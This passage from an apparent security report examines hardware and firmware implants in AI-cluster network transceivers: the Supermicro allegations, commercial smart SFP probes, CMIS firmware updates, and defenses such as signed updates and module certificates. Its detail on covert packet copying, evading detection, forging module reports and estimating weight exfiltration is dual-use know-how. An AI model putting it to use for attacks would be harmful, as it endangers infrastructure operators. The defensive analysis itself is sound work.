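Supermicro replied that it knew of no unauthorized components and that no customer had reported any. AT&T, Verizon and Sprint denied being affected, and Sprint added that it had no Supermicro equipment in its network. Vice's *The Cybersecurity World Is Debating WTF Is Going on* also reported denials from T-Mobile, CenturyLink, Cox and Comcast. After these seven denials, few large companies still fit the description, although some smaller or less obvious ones do. A company could also truthfully say it "is not affected" after removing the server.

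Summaries of the affair often overstate what officials said about the connector. The FBI declined to say whether it knew of the discovery. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials, but they were responding to the first story. Norway's security authority had known of "an issue" with Supermicro products since June and could not confirm Bloomberg's details. Dan Coats, then US Director of National Intelligence, gave the broadest rebuttal. He said officials had seen no evidence of manipulation of Supermicro products, as quoted in a later statement by Supermicro (2021).

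In December 2018, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a representative sample of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) identified the firm as Nardello, citing a person familiar with the work. The sample included recent boards and the type shown in Bloomberg's first story. Supermicro did not mention the telecom company's server or its connector, or say how many boards were tested. If one board in 10,000 had an implant, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 1% chance of including it. The test is reasonable evidence against widespread tampering, but very weak evidence on whether a single server was altered in transit.

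In *The Long Hack*, a follow-up for Bloomberg, Robertson and Riley (2021) reported that US investigators had found altered startup code and added chips in Supermicro equipment over several years. Some of their sources spoke on the record, including a former technology executive who said the US Air Force had briefed him about the chips. Schneier, who had dismissed the 2018 allegations partly because nobody had produced a photograph, changed his mind and wrote in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, "I seem to have been wrong." Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, criticised the reliance on anonymous and second-hand sources and asked why no chip had turned up in public. Robertson and Riley acknowledged that no customer had admitted finding one. The chips they described were on motherboards, so even full confirmation of their story would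 not show that the connector implant existed.

Appleboum gave Bloomberg documents and analysis, but Bloomberg published none of them. The public has no photograph or X-ray of the connector, no network recording and no laboratory report. Sepio could not analyse the chip further after the company took the server away. When Vice asked about Bloomberg's first story, the hardware security researcher Omer Shvartz said he would want to see the bare chip or an X-ray image, which he called standard procedure. The connector claim is technically plausible because the NSA had a similar prototype, FIREWALK, ten years earlier. But the claim still depends on one named witness, whose company sells a product for finding such implants, so operators should treat it as unconfirmed.

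### Copper management ports and optical ports

In an AI cluster, the connector most like FIREWALK's is the RJ45 port of the baseboard management controller, which is slow and lightly used. On some server boards it shares a housing with two USB ports, the same shape that the NSA used. The management ports on switches, power distribution units and cooling equipment are often similar. Some servers also have copper ports that run at 10 gigabits per second, which is faster than the speed listed for FIREWALK, though a modern chip might be able to handle it. A serial console port can also use an RJ45 socket, but it doesn't carry Ethernet.

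ServeTheHome advises operators to keep management controllers off the public internet, restrict outgoing connections from their network and replace default passwords. Those restrictions should cut off an implant that reports over the ordinary network, as the one in Appleboum's account may have done. They would not stop one that uses a radio link, as FIREWALK was designed to do. If operators also encrypt administrators' sessions and prevent management controllers from contacting one another, an implant in one socket would have trouble reading passwords or reaching another server.

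Fast optical ports are a poor place for a socket implant. Their cages normally contain no transformers or chips among which another chip could hide, and an inspector can look into an empty cage but not a sealed RJ45 socket. The data moves up to 800 times faster than on FIREWALK's gigabit link, and the electrical path is so finely tuned that an added chip would probably disturb the signal unless it received and re-sent everything, which would take far more power and cooling than a connector provides. The pluggable transceiver in the cage already has both, and it handles every bit as part of its normal function.

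## Transceivers that contain a processor

Several companies openly sell transceivers that can read, copy and create network traffic. Telephone and internet companies buy them to measure their networks without installing separate test equipment. These modules fit the same ports as ordinary transceivers and carry traffic in the same way, so they show what an implant in a transceiver could do, even if nobody has ever found one. Nearly all of them run at 1 or 10 gigabits per second, while the fastest links in an AI cluster run at 800 or more.

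### Probes that copy selected packets

In ntop's *SFProbe*, a developer of traffic-analysis software recalls that the test-equipment maker Agilent asked for his help in 2004 with a network probe that would fit inside an SFP module. Switches already need these modules, and traffic enters and leaves through them. Another test company, JDSU, bought the Agilent division in May 2010, according to Lightwave's *JDSU offers PacketPortal cloud-based monitoring and troubleshooting*. JDSU launched the product, PacketPortal, on 16 February 2012, when more than ten service providers were already trying it, according to IoT Now (2012). The business is now called Viavi.

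Broadband Technology Report's *JDSU PacketPortal* describes how the probe examines packets in both directions at the full speed of the link, time-stamps and copies them, wraps the copies securely in a new packet and inserts it into the network. The network delivers this packet like any other, so a PacketPortal module needs no radio or extra cable to send out what it has copied.

*Validating network traffic policy* (Dufour and Scott, 2016), a patent by two of the developers, describes how the module chooses packets. A controller elsewhere on the network sends the module a pattern of bits, such as an address or port number, and a chip in the module compares passing packets with that pattern in real time. The module can also generate packets. To avoid disturbing customers, it can limit them to times when the link is idle or less than 80% busy, or keep them below 10% of the link's capacity. The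 same limits would help a covert device avoid notice, because its packets would not noticeably delay other traffic.

Dufour and Scott call the module's performance "indistinguishable" from that of a regular transceiver in ordinary network functions. Their claim comes from a patent rather than a test report, but it is believable because service providers would be unlikely to put a probe on live links if it disrupted them.

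Accounts differ on which kind of chip JDSU used. Lightwave reported an FPGA, while the patent and ntop describe an ASIC, a chip with logic fixed at manufacture. JDSU may have used an FPGA first and an ASIC later. An ASIC uses less power and costs less per unit when made in large numbers, but is expensive to design. An attacker who wanted only a few dozen modules would probably use an FPGA, so an unexplained FPGA is one thing an examiner could look for.

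SFP probes were limited to 1 gigabit per second until February 2016, when Viavi (2016) announced a 10-gigabit version of the same size. Viavi lists smart modules at those two speeds and none faster.

Cisco sells a similar range called sensor SFPs, formerly sold under another company's brand, Accedian (Cisco, 2025). Each module contains an FPGA and has its own IP address, and administrators can upgrade its firmware and FPGA design over the network. The modules can generate test traffic at full link speed, and the 1-gigabit models can also capture packets and send them to a remote analyst. Cisco doesn't offer packet capture on the 10-gigabit models, which suggests exporting live traffic gets harder as links get faster.

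By default, Cisco's modules request an address from the network and announce themselves to neighbouring equipment, which an implant would not do. Two other features are relevant to detection. The FPGA takes longer to start than the industry specification for modules allows, and a host's timing records might show the delay if they are precise enough. The modules can also report a working link when the fibre is unplugged, so the link status a host sees does not always reflect the state of the fibre. This setting is on by default so that administrators can still reach the module.

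A module's length is a less reliable clue. Cisco's 1-gigabit optical models are 56.6 millimetres long, about the same as an ordinary SFP, and draw 1.75 watts. The 10-gigabit models are 64.5 to 72 millimetres long and draw 2.6 to 3.0 watts.

### A Linux computer for about $150

The Smart SFP from the Russian company Plumspace is closer to a general-purpose computer. Cartwright-Cox, the network engineer who found the relabelled 10-gigabit module, bought three for himself and two friends at about $150 each. He called them "a bit of a terrifying concept" in *Ghost in the ethernet optic*, written under the name benjojo (2022).

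The module had a single-core ARMv7 processor, 512 megabytes of memory and about 4 gigabytes of storage, half of it usable. It ran Debian, a common version of Linux, and he could log in to it over the network as he would to any server. He compared it to the first Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. The module had about five times the memory of FIREWALK, the NSA's socket implant, and cost about a seventieth as much, although FIREWALK's price included a radio and covert packaging.

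An FPGA in the module handles the traffic, and the Linux computer receives only what the FPGA passes to it. The standard software lets the owner choose two destination ports, the numbers that identify services such as web or name lookups. The FPGA then copies packets for those ports to the Linux computer while the originals continue to their destination. Because the filter checks only the destination port, it usually misses the replies. More expensive software adds finer filters and can send copies of matching packets, wrapped inside other packets, to a machine elsewhere on the network.

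Another function lets the module answer on some ports of another device's address. Plumspace intended it for managing the module without giving it its own address. benjojo saw that it could also let the module impersonate a service that other machines rely on. He struggled to get it working and gave up, because each mistake forced him to reset the module to its factory state. Impersonation is therefore plausible, but he did not demonstrate it.

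The module's optical side ran at a gigabit per second, but its Linux system seemed unable to handle more than 125 megabits per second. The module was also much longer than a normal SFP. Its case reached about 40°C after ten minutes and later 55 to 60°C, too hot to handle comfortably without gloves. Some ordinary high-speed modules also run hot, but a 1-gigabit module normally shouldn't.

Plumspace's *Smart SFP Introduction* (2021) offers 1- and 10-gigabit Smart SFPs and suggests using them as network taps, routers or gateways to private networks. It also claims that a Smart SFP uses about as much power as a regular one. However, the slide appears to compare a smart module with a range of 20 kilometres to an ordinary module with a range of 100 to 120 kilometres, which needs a stronger laser. The smart module would compare less favourably with an ordinary short-range module, the kind most common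 inside a data centre.

Plumspace could also supply modules with part numbers and EEPROM identities equivalent to those of well-known brands. This has an ordinary commercial purpose, because some switches reject modules from unfamiliar makers, but a switch's inventory may then list a Linux computer as a standard branded transceiver. The company also told customers that they could benefit from simpler purchasing rules by buying the device as an SFP rather than as a measurement probe. Purchase records may therefore be little help in finding out whether an operator already owns smart transceivers.

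### FlexSFP

In these commercial products, the maker decides what the FPGA does. FlexSFP, which Tulumello and colleagues presented at the HotNets conference in November 2025, lets the owner program the FPGA. They see FlexSFP as a cheap way to add functions such as a firewall to old switches, one port at a time. They based their prototype on a commercial module that follows a Microchip reference design. Microchip's *Smart SFP+* promotes a ready-made module of this kind, developed with the German company PRO DESIGN.

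The FPGA sits between the module's electrical and optical sides. On each side, a block of logic turns the incoming signal into Ethernet packets. A processing engine between the two blocks can read, change or drop the packets before they leave. A small processor, also built from the FPGA's logic, sets up the laser and loads the engine's tables at start-up. The simplest layout processes traffic in one direction only. If a single engine handles both directions, it must run at twice the rate.

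To test the module, Tulumello and colleagues programmed it to do address translation, replacing the source address of each outgoing packet with another from a table with room for 32,768 entries. A simple end-to-end test confirmed that the module kept up with a full 10 gigabits per second. This goes further than the PacketPortal probe's copying, because the module altered live traffic at full speed.

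The whole design used 31,455 of the FPGA's 192,408 logic elements, or 16%. Address translation used less than 5%, and the two Ethernet blocks and the processor used the rest. The design also used 26% of the chip's larger memory blocks, almost all for the address table. This left most of the chip free for other functions.

Some functions would still not fit. Tulumello and colleagues compared their chip with the published requirements of four other FPGA designs, and cautioned that the figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Pigasus, an intrusion-detection system that searches the contents of packets for signs of attack, would need about twice the logic and nearly five times the memory that the chip has. A gateway that encrypts traffic with IPsec would need twice the logic and three times the memory. A processor for small packet-handling programs would fit comfortably. A module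 like this could recognise packets by their addresses and ports and make simple changes to them, but it would probably lack the capacity to search everything inside them or encrypt a whole link.

The researchers estimated that each module would cost about $300 to make, falling towards $250 in larger quantities. The FPGA accounts for about $200 of that when bought in quantities of 1,000 or more. An ordinary 10-gigabit module costs around $10, and the remaining parts and assembly would add $50 to $100. The estimate is not a market price, because no vendor sold such programmable modules at production scale.

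They measured power with a network adapter connected to a computer's Thunderbolt port:

| Adapter | Power drawn | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| With no module | 3.800 W | |
| With an ordinary SFP at full traffic | 4.693 W | 0.893 W |
| With FlexSFP | 5.320 W | 0.627 W |

FlexSFP therefore used about 1.5 watts, 70% more than the ordinary module. An operator might be able to find such modules by measuring a difference of that size. But the researchers reported only one figure for each case, and ordinary transceiver models also differ in power use, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable a power check would be.

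Tulumello and colleagues also proposed reprogramming FlexSFP over the network. The module would check that an update came from an authorised source, save the new design and restart. They described this as a plan and did not report testing it. Cisco already upgrades the FPGAs in its sensor modules remotely. An implant with this ability could be harmless when an examiner tests it and receive its real function later.

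### From 10 to 800 gigabits per second

The FlexSFP design moves 64 bits through the chip per clock cycle at 156.25 MHz, which gives exactly 10 gigabits per second. At the same clock speed, an 800-gigabit link would need a path 5,120 bits wide, with 80 times as much parallel wiring and logic. Quadrupling the clock speed would reduce the width to 1,280 bits. Handling both directions in one engine would double either width.

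A wide path also complicates the logic. The smallest Ethernet packet takes up 84 bytes on the wire, including the required gap before the next one. At 10 gigabits per second, the chip has more than ten clock cycles to process each one. At 800 gigabits per second, seven or eight can arrive in a single cycle, so the chip would need several copies of its packet-reading logic running in parallel. The FlexSFP chip's 13.3 megabits of memory would also fill almost at once at that speed.

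| Link speed | Path width at 156.25 MHz | Smallest packets per clock tick | Time to fill 13.3 megabits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 64 bits | 0.1 | 1.3 milliseconds |
| 100 Gb/s | 640 bits | 1 | 0.13 milliseconds |
| 400 Gb/s | 2,560 bits | 4 | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 800 Gb/s | 5,120 bits | 8 | 0.02 milliseconds |

AI traffic is somewhat easier to process than this worst case, because large transfers normally use packets of several thousand bytes, which would give the chip a few ticks per packet. It would still have to keep up with any short packets or miss some of them.

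Getting the data into the chip is another obstacle. The FlexSFP chip has two serial connections, one for each side of the module, that each run at up to 12.7 gigabits per second. An 800-gigabit module typically has eight channels of 100 gigabits per second on the host side alone. It also spreads the data across those channels and protects it with an error-correcting code, and an implant would have to undo both steps before it could read a packet. The DSP in a normal module recovers the bits but does not need to find the packets among them.

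An SFP module has little room for a processor. Microchip's *PolarFire FPGA SFP+ Features* gives the FPGA's size as 11 by 14.5 millimetres, and Cisco's modules are 13.4 millimetres wide on the outside, so the chip takes up most of the width. An OSFP module has more room, but in an 800-gigabit design a DSP, lasers and amplifiers already fill much of it.

Heat may be the tighter limit. FlexSFP drew 0.63 watts more than an ordinary module. Multiplying that by 80 gives about 50 watts, nearly twice what NVIDIA's highest-power active cables draw. This crude estimate is probably too high, because some of the 0.63 watts goes to functions whose power use doesn't grow with speed, and Tulumello and colleagues point out that their FPGA uses an old 28-nanometre manufacturing process. Even if a newer chip used a fifth of the power, an implant would add about 10 watts to a module that the host may already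 have trouble cooling.

An attacker can avoid much of this by handling only a few packets, as FIREWALK did. The normal circuits carry the traffic, and the part that stores, analyses and sends the copied packets can be small and slow. The Plumspace module works this way, with an FPGA that keeps up with the link and a processor that can handle only an eighth of the traffic.

Even to select one packet among billions, the implant has to check the header of every packet at full speed, which is the hardest step. It could instead look at a random sample, say one packet in a thousand, and have far more time for each. Sampling might reveal which machines communicate with each other, but it would usually miss a single password and could not produce a complete copy of a model.

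Few of these problems arise on the management network. Servers usually connect to it over copper, but the links between its switches often use SFP modules at 1 or 10 gigabits per second. Smart transceivers already on sale fit those links, and a single one could carry administrators' traffic for a whole row of racks.

### How long a terabyte would take to leave

In one test, benjojo set up an encrypted tunnel between the Plumspace module and another machine. Data moved at 10.2 megabits per second in one direction and 3.41 in the other. Judging from his log, the faster direction was probably from the module to the other machine.

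A model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 10.2 megabits per second would take about nine days. At the slower rate it would take 27 days.

The nine-day figure holds only if the tunnel runs continuously at its measured speed, nobody notices about 110 gigabytes a day going to an unfamiliar destination, and the weights cross this link in a readable form. If the operator encrypts the link, the module would have nothing useful to select.

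The module must also reach an address outside the cluster. It can put packets on its own link, but they will arrive only if the network has a route to the destination and no firewall blocks them. Many storage and GPU networks have no route to the internet. On those networks, the module would have to send the data to another compromised machine that has one, which gives defenders a second compromised device to find.

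Storage inside the module is also a constraint, because the weights pass through much faster than the tunnel can send them. On a gigabit link, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to pass, and in that time the tunnel can send about 10 gigabytes, or 1%. The module can store only 2 gigabytes more to send later. The same weights would have to load roughly 80 to 100 times for the module to copy them all, and it would have to keep track of which parts it had already sent. On a faster link, the tunnel would have less time to send data during each load, so more loads would be needed, up to about 500. An attacker would get only a fragment of the weights from a server that loads a model once and then runs it for weeks.

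Better equipment could send data much faster. benjojo had to use a slower form of the tunnel software because the module's Linux version was too old for the efficient one. If the processor could send at its full 125 megabits per second, a terabyte would take 18 hours. An FPGA that wrapped and forwarded packets itself, as the PacketPortal probe does, could use nearly all the link's spare capacity. The rate would then be limited by the building's outbound connection and by how much traffic could leave without someone monitoring that connection noticing.

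A module with its own radio would not need a route out through the host network. Conclusive Engineering's *ETH-SFP-LTE* is a Linux computer in an SFP module with its own mobile-network connection, meant for emergency access to remote equipment. The company lists it as "upcoming" and offers a waiting list, so it may never have gone on sale. The company specifies a 1 GHz processor, up to 2 gigabytes of memory and network speeds up to 2.5 gigabits per second. The radio uses low-speed mobile standards meant for meters and sensors, which reach around 1 megabit per second at best. Sending a terabyte at that speed would take about three months. The module also has a connector for an external antenna, which would be easy to see on the front of a switch.

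These limits matter far less for small secrets. A password or an encryption key of a few kilobytes would pass through the 10.2-megabit-per-second tunnel in a few milliseconds and would probably go unnoticed in the traffic records.

### Faster smart modules and the absence of a known attack

Some 400 and 800 gigabit-per-second modules contain capable processors, but their makers use the word "smart" in another sense. These are coherent modules, which encode data in several properties of the light at once so that it can travel long distances. An AI company would use them between buildings or sites, not between servers in the same hall.

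OIF's *Management of Smart Optical Modules* (2024) defines a smart module as one with its own network address that administrators can manage by sending it packets. Usually, only the host can change a module's settings, over slow management wires. With a smart module, a controller elsewhere on the network can adjust the optical settings directly, so operators don't have to wait for an update to the host's software. The white paper proposes an architecture and leaves the technical details to later work.

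Vendors have begun to offer transceivers that can be managed without going through the host. Optical Connections (2024) reported that emerging 800-gigabit coherent modules can be managed both through the host and independently of it. Nokia's March 2025 brochure *Seamless Deployment and Operation of Pluggable Optical Engines in Any Network Platform* describes software that normally reaches the module through a small program on the host. If the host doesn't have that program, the software can reach the module over the link that carries users' data, on a logically separate network.

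Such a module must be able to pick out the management packets meant for it and add its replies to the traffic. A PacketPortal probe does much more, and neither OIF nor Nokia mentions copying or changing users' packets. Still, some very fast modules have a legitimate way to communicate over the network without going through the host. An attacker who controlled a module's firmware might be able to misuse this channel.

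A search found no commercial transceivers that process users' packets at 25 gigabits per second or more. Such a module could still exist as a custom design or an unannounced product, particularly at 25 or 100 gigabits per second, where the engineering is less demanding. In late 2025, Tulumello and colleagues, who work on the problem, listed the move to larger and faster modules as an open research question.

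These product documents, news reports and research papers contain no confirmed case of a malicious transceiver. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because vendors have little reason to publicise one, victims often keep such discoveries quiet, and few operators examine their modules closely enough to find an implant.

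## Altered firmware in ordinary transceivers and active cables

An attacker can turn a genuine transceiver into an implant by replacing its firmware, and an X-ray image will not show the change. The attacker may not need to touch the module, because many modern modules and active cables accept new firmware from the switch or network adapter they plug into. Manufacturers allow this so that they can fix faults without recalling thousands of parts.

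### How a host manages a module

A module connects to its host through fast contacts that carry the network's data and a slow two-wire bus that carries settings, measurements and commands. CMIS defines what travels on the bus. The host starts every exchange there, and the module replies. A module that needs attention can only raise an interrupt signal and wait for the host to read the cause.

OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)*, version 5.3 (2024), defines how the module appears to the host as a block of memory. The host can address 256 bytes at a time. The lower 128 bytes always hold essentials such as temperature and alarms, while the upper 128 show whichever page the host has selected.

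| Page | Contents |
|---|---|
| 00h | Vendor name, part number, serial number, date code, maximum power |
| 01h | Optional functions that the module supports |
| 02h | Thresholds for warnings and alarms |
| 10h and 11h | Controls and status for each data channel |
| 13h and 14h | Test patterns, loopback and error measurements |
| 9Fh and A0h to AFh | Command messages |

A passive copper cable normally has only a small fixed memory and cannot act on commands. In a transceiver or active cable, a microcontroller updates the memory pages that the host reads. When the host reads the laser current, it gets the number that the microcontroller's program wrote to the page.

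Memory pages work well for small settings but not for a whole firmware file, so version 4.0 of CMIS, published in May 2019, added command messages. The host writes a command number, some lengths, a one-byte check code and up to 120 bytes of content into page 9Fh. Pages A0h to AFh have room for another 2,048 bytes. The module carries out the command, sets a flag when it has finished, and puts its reply in the same pages. The check code is the inverted sum of the message's bytes. It catches most accidental errors but doesn't protect against tampering, because anyone who can write a message can also calculate the code.

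OIF (2026) announced the release of CMIS 5.4 in June 2026. The announcement does not list the changes, so modules built to 5.4 may differ in some details from 5.3.

### Downloading, starting and committing new firmware

Lim and Forsythe (2024) told an OIF seminar, in *CMIS Command Data Block (CDB)*, that earlier management standards for transceivers had no common method of updating firmware. Lim manages firmware at the optics maker Lumentum, and Forsythe is an engineer at the connector maker TE Connectivity. Under CMIS, a module normally has room for two firmware images, A and B, and may also have a factory image. The host replaces either A or B while the other runs.

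The host first sends command 0041h to learn which optional steps the module supports, how large a block it accepts and how long each step may take. It then starts the download with command 0101h, which includes the header of the manufacturer's file. The module marks the spare image as invalid until the download succeeds. The host sends the rest of the file in short messages that carry up to 116 bytes each or long ones that carry up to 2,048. A one-megabyte file would take about 8,600 short messages or 490 long ones. Lim and Forsythe estimate that a slow background download may take about an hour.

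Command 0107h marks the end of the file transfer. The module may then check the file, but OIF warns hosts not to assume that every module does so fully. Command 0109h runs the new image, and command 010Ah commits it, so the module uses it after every restart. The host can try the new image before committing it, and if the image causes trouble, a restart brings back the old one.

Some modules can change firmware images without interrupting traffic, although Lim and Forsythe caution that this works only on a best-effort basis. Operators therefore can't rely on a dropped link to reveal a firmware change.

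If investigators unplug a suspect module during the trial period, it loses power and will next start from the committed image, which may be the genuine one. Before unplugging it, they should record which image is running and which is committed, and later examine both.

CMIS defines how a firmware file reaches the module but not how to protect it. According to Lim and Forsythe, the designers deliberately left file formats, signatures and encryption to module vendors. When they worked on the method in 2018, host makers wanted to pass the file on without processing it. As a result, a host that follows only the standard can't tell a genuine file from an altered one.

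A password is unlikely to help either. Since version 5.0, published in May 2021, the standard has barred modules from requiring a password for its standardized functions, which appears to include firmware updates. Anyone who controls the host's management software can therefore attempt an update, and whether it succeeds depends on the module's own checks.

The attacker still has to write firmware that works. Each vendor has its own hardware and file format, and outsiders struggle to get documentation, as Cartwright-Cox found when he looked for datasheets. An intelligence agency could reverse-engineer a popular module or steal its source code. This effort would be more worthwhile than for a hardware implant, because one altered file can go into every module of the same model.

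A module that rejects CMIS firmware commands may still be vulnerable to this attack. OIF acknowledges that some vendors have their own update methods, so commands outside the standard may still change the firmware.

### What the microcontroller can do

The microcontroller sets the lasers' power and adjusts the filters that clean up electrical signals. It can turn channels off, and in many modules it can start a loopback, a test in which the module sends data back the way it came. Altered firmware could do any of this without an instruction from the host. It could briefly drop a link or weaken the signal until error correction starts to fail.

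The same program produces the module's reports, so an altered version could mask its own effects. The module might report normal laser power to the host while degrading the link. Altered firmware could also raise false alarms on a healthy link, leading a technician to replace the wrong part.

Operators can check some of these reports against other equipment. The module at the far end measures the light it receives, and the host counts errors in the data it receives. If one module reports normal output while the other receives very little light, the most likely cause is a dirty connector or a damaged fibre. But if the difference remains after operators move the module to a new port with a clean fibre, the module is faulty or is reporting false numbers.

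The microcontroller normally has no access to the network's data. An 800-gigabit link carries 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, far too much for a small management processor, so the data pass through other chips. An attacker would need to control one of those chips to read or change the data.

### How far new firmware can change a DSP

OIF lists DSP code among the items a vendor may include in a firmware update, along with the microcontroller's program and stored data. The DSP handles every bit on the link, so its firmware might seem ideal for spying.

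The hardware limits what that firmware can do. The parts of a DSP that recover, correct and resend data have to work at full speed, so designers generally build them as fixed circuits. The firmware can configure those circuits and switch functions on or off, but it cannot add a circuit that searches for packets, as someone could with an FPGA. How much the firmware can change depends on the chip. A buyer can ask the DSP's manufacturer for a list of what its firmware can control, including any memory used to capture data for debugging.

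CMIS is a partial guide to what altered firmware could do. It has controls for generating and checking test patterns, looping data back and counting errors. Some modules can rearrange host-side channels, and others that combine several signals into one can replace a host's data with a stream they generate. Altered firmware could use these functions to cut, corrupt or misdirect traffic, but none of them selects or stores packets.

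In version 5.3, OIF introduced a command for reading RMON statistics, a name that usually refers to counts of Ethernet packets. OIF therefore seems to expect that some modules will recognise where packets begin and end. In 2026 it also started a project on DSPs that encrypt traffic with MACsec, the standard for encrypting Ethernet on a single link, and such chips have to process packets. As these designs spread, it will become less safe to assume that a module's DSP handles only a stream of bits.

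Even if altered firmware captured some data, it would need a way to send it out. The management bus has a typical top speed of 1 megahertz and uses nine clock cycles per byte, so sending a terabyte over it would take about 104 days, and the host would have to keep reading the data throughout. An attacker with that much control of the host could copy the model weights directly. The network link would be faster, but the DSP would have to be able to build packets to use it.

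For most modules, altered firmware is a practical way to disrupt a cluster but a very poor way to steal a model. Someone who wants to copy traffic would do better with a smart transceiver, which already has the necessary processor.

### Attacks from the module on the host

An attacker could also use an altered module to attack the host. A host usually reads a module's memory as soon as someone plugs it in, and the software that reads it often runs with high privileges, as an operating system driver or a management program on the switch. If that software has a suitable bug, malformed data from the module could crash it or even give the attacker control of the host.

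Length fields are an obvious place to look for such bugs. The module fills in the length of its own reply, and the field can hold any number up to 255, although a short reply has room for only 120 bytes. OIF reserves values from 121 to 239 and uses the higher ones to count extra pages. A program that copied the number of bytes given in the field without checking it could overwrite its own memory. A module that sends a digital certificate gives the certificate's length in a field that goes up to 65,535, although the pages for long replies hold only 2,048 bytes. Certificates are also complicated to decode, so using them to detect false modules adds code that those modules could attack.

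Management software copies a module's vendor name and serial number into logs, databases and web pages that administrators open. If a program treats this text as a command or as web page code, an attacker may be able to get into an administrator's account. Programmers can prevent this by accepting only plain characters and escaping the text before displaying it.

A module can also disrupt its host by not responding. CMIS allows a module to block all access for up to 4.96 seconds while it processes certain commands. If it stays unavailable after that, OIF suggests that the host reset it or cut its power. A host that waits without a time limit could hang. If several modules share a bus, one that holds a wire at the wrong voltage could stop the host from reaching the others as well.

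An attack on the host would be particularly useful for getting back into a switch after its owner has cleaned it. Suppose an attacker takes over a switch and alters the firmware in its modules. If the owner then reinstalls the switch's software, the attacker loses access, but the modules keep their altered firmware. If the reinstalled software has a bug that a module can exploit, the attacker may regain control. This is a good reason to replace the modules when rebuilding a switch after a serious break-in, or at least to have the manufacturer restore them.

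Switch makers can look for these bugs with a simulated module that sends wrong lengths, invalid text and endless refusals. They can also decode module data in a separate program with few privileges, so that an attacker who succeeds gains little. Operators probably cannot fix the host software themselves, but they can ask for evidence of such tests before they buy.

### Copied names and serial numbers

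Many hosts read page 00h to decide whether a module is an approved model. The page has a checksum, but anyone who changes the data can recalculate it. None of the data is secret, so anyone with a genuine module can read its identity and may be able to copy it to another module.

Ordinary traders already appear to change modules' identities. Cartwright-Cox bought a relabelled module, and Plumspace has offered to match the identities of well-known brands. Neither case involved spying, but an attacker could use the same method to make a substituted module look familiar.

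Inventory software can still catch careless copies. If two installed modules have the same serial number, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The manufacturer may also be able to confirm that it never issued a certain number, or that it shipped the module with that number to a different customer. These checks fail if the attacker intercepts a module and gives its serial number to the replacement.

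Some modules record how many seconds they have spent in each of several temperature ranges. A supposedly new module with thousands of hours on record is either used or relabelled. An empty record is much weaker evidence that a module is new, because CMIS includes a command to clear the record.

### Reading the firmware back

An operator might be able to find altered firmware by requesting a copy from the module and comparing it with the manufacturer's file. CMIS has commands for this readback, but modules don't have to support them. Lim and Forsythe note that vendors may disallow it for security reasons, since it would also let competitors and attackers copy the firmware.

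Where readback exists, it may return the wrong image, because it reads the bank that received the latest update, which isn't always the one running. The operator also needs a readback file from the vendor. The file's header specifies which parts the module returns, and those may not include the DSP's code.

A more basic problem is that the running firmware supplies the data that the host reads back. Lim and Forsythe advise vendors to read the data from permanent memory instead of a temporary copy, but a host can't confirm that the module has done so. Altered firmware could return a stored copy of the genuine file. A match therefore proves only that the module could supply the expected bytes. The version number has the same weakness, because the firmware also reports it.

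Readback is still useful against mistakes and unsophisticated attacks, and any mismatch needs an explanation. But a match is not enough to clear a module that an intelligence agency may have altered.

Reinstalling the genuine firmware has a similar limitation, because an altered program that manages the update could report success and keep itself in place. A reliable repair requires either code that the altered program cannot change, such as a permanent startup program, or equipment that writes directly to the memory chip. Laboratories can also use such equipment to read a chip without relying on the module's firmware, though many microcontrollers block outside access to their internal memory.

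### Signed updates and secure boot

A digital signature lets the module reject an altered firmware file. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a secret key, and the module checks the signature with the matching public key before accepting the file. Changing even one byte makes the check fail. Lim and Forsythe suggest signing as one way to make sure a module accepts only the correct file, but CMIS doesn't require it.

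An operator can test for this protection by sending an altered but harmless file to a few sample modules, which should all reject it. The manufacturer should help design the test, because a module that accepts a damaged file may stop working.

Signed updates protect only the official update process. Someone with physical possession of the module may be able to write to its memory directly. Secure boot guards against this by checking the firmware's signature each time the module starts. The check must begin in code that nobody can change after manufacture, or an attacker could remove it. Because secure boot checks the firmware only at startup, an attacker who exploits a bug in the running program could still keep control until the next restart.

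An attacker could also install an old, genuine firmware version with a known security flaw, since its signature is still valid, and then exploit the flaw. Manufacturers can prevent this by making modules refuse anything older than a certain version. However, CMIS explicitly supports downgrades, and operators may not like the restriction because going back to the previous version is often the quickest fix for a bad update.

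NVIDIA lists secure firmware boot and update for its 1.6-terabit Vera Rubin module, so this kind of protection is reaching the newest AI clusters. That phrase doesn't specify which of the module's chips are protected. If the module checks only the microcontroller's program, an attacker might still alter the DSP's code. Signing also doesn't protect against an attacker who steals the manufacturer's signing key or changes the firmware before the manufacturer signs it.

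### The device certificate and the signed challenge

Version 5.3 of CMIS added a standard way for a module to prove its identity, but support is optional. OIF counts every module that complied with version 5.2 as compliant with 5.3, so a module can be compliant without having the new function. To find out whether a module has it, the host has to send command 0044h. The reply includes details such as the lengths of the certificate and signature, and the longest time the module may take to sign.

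With command 0400h or 0401h, the host then reads a certificate that the manufacturer installed. The certificate contains the module's serial number, product ID and public key, and a signature from a certificate authority. If the host doesn't trust that authority directly, it can follow a chain of up to four certificates to one it does trust. A certificate with a 3,072-bit RSA key, a common type, takes up about 1,200 bytes, or 11 short messages.

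Anyone can copy a certificate, so the module also has to prove that it holds the matching private key. The host creates a random message, calculates its digest (a short fingerprint), and sends the digest with command 0402h or 0403h. The module signs the digest. The host then collects the signature with command 0404h or 0405h and checks it against the public key in the certificate. Because the message is new each time, a signature recorded from an earlier exchange will fail the check.

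The host should then compare the serial number in the certificate with the one on page 00h and with the operator's purchase records. Without that comparison, any genuine module from the same manufacturer could pass as any other.

This is much stronger than checking a name, because an impostor module would need access to a genuine private key, perhaps by containing the security chip from a real module or by forwarding the challenge to one. An attacker might do this for a single valuable target, but it would be expensive for a seller of cheap counterfeits.

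The certificate helps much less when the module is genuine and only its firmware has changed. The module signs only the digest that the host sent, and neither the certificate nor the signature describes the running firmware. Altered firmware could therefore pass the digest to the module's security hardware and return a valid signature. OIF writes that a secure identity can provide assurance of a module's integrity as well as its authenticity, but a valid signature supports integrity only if secure boot prevents altered firmware from running or from using the key.

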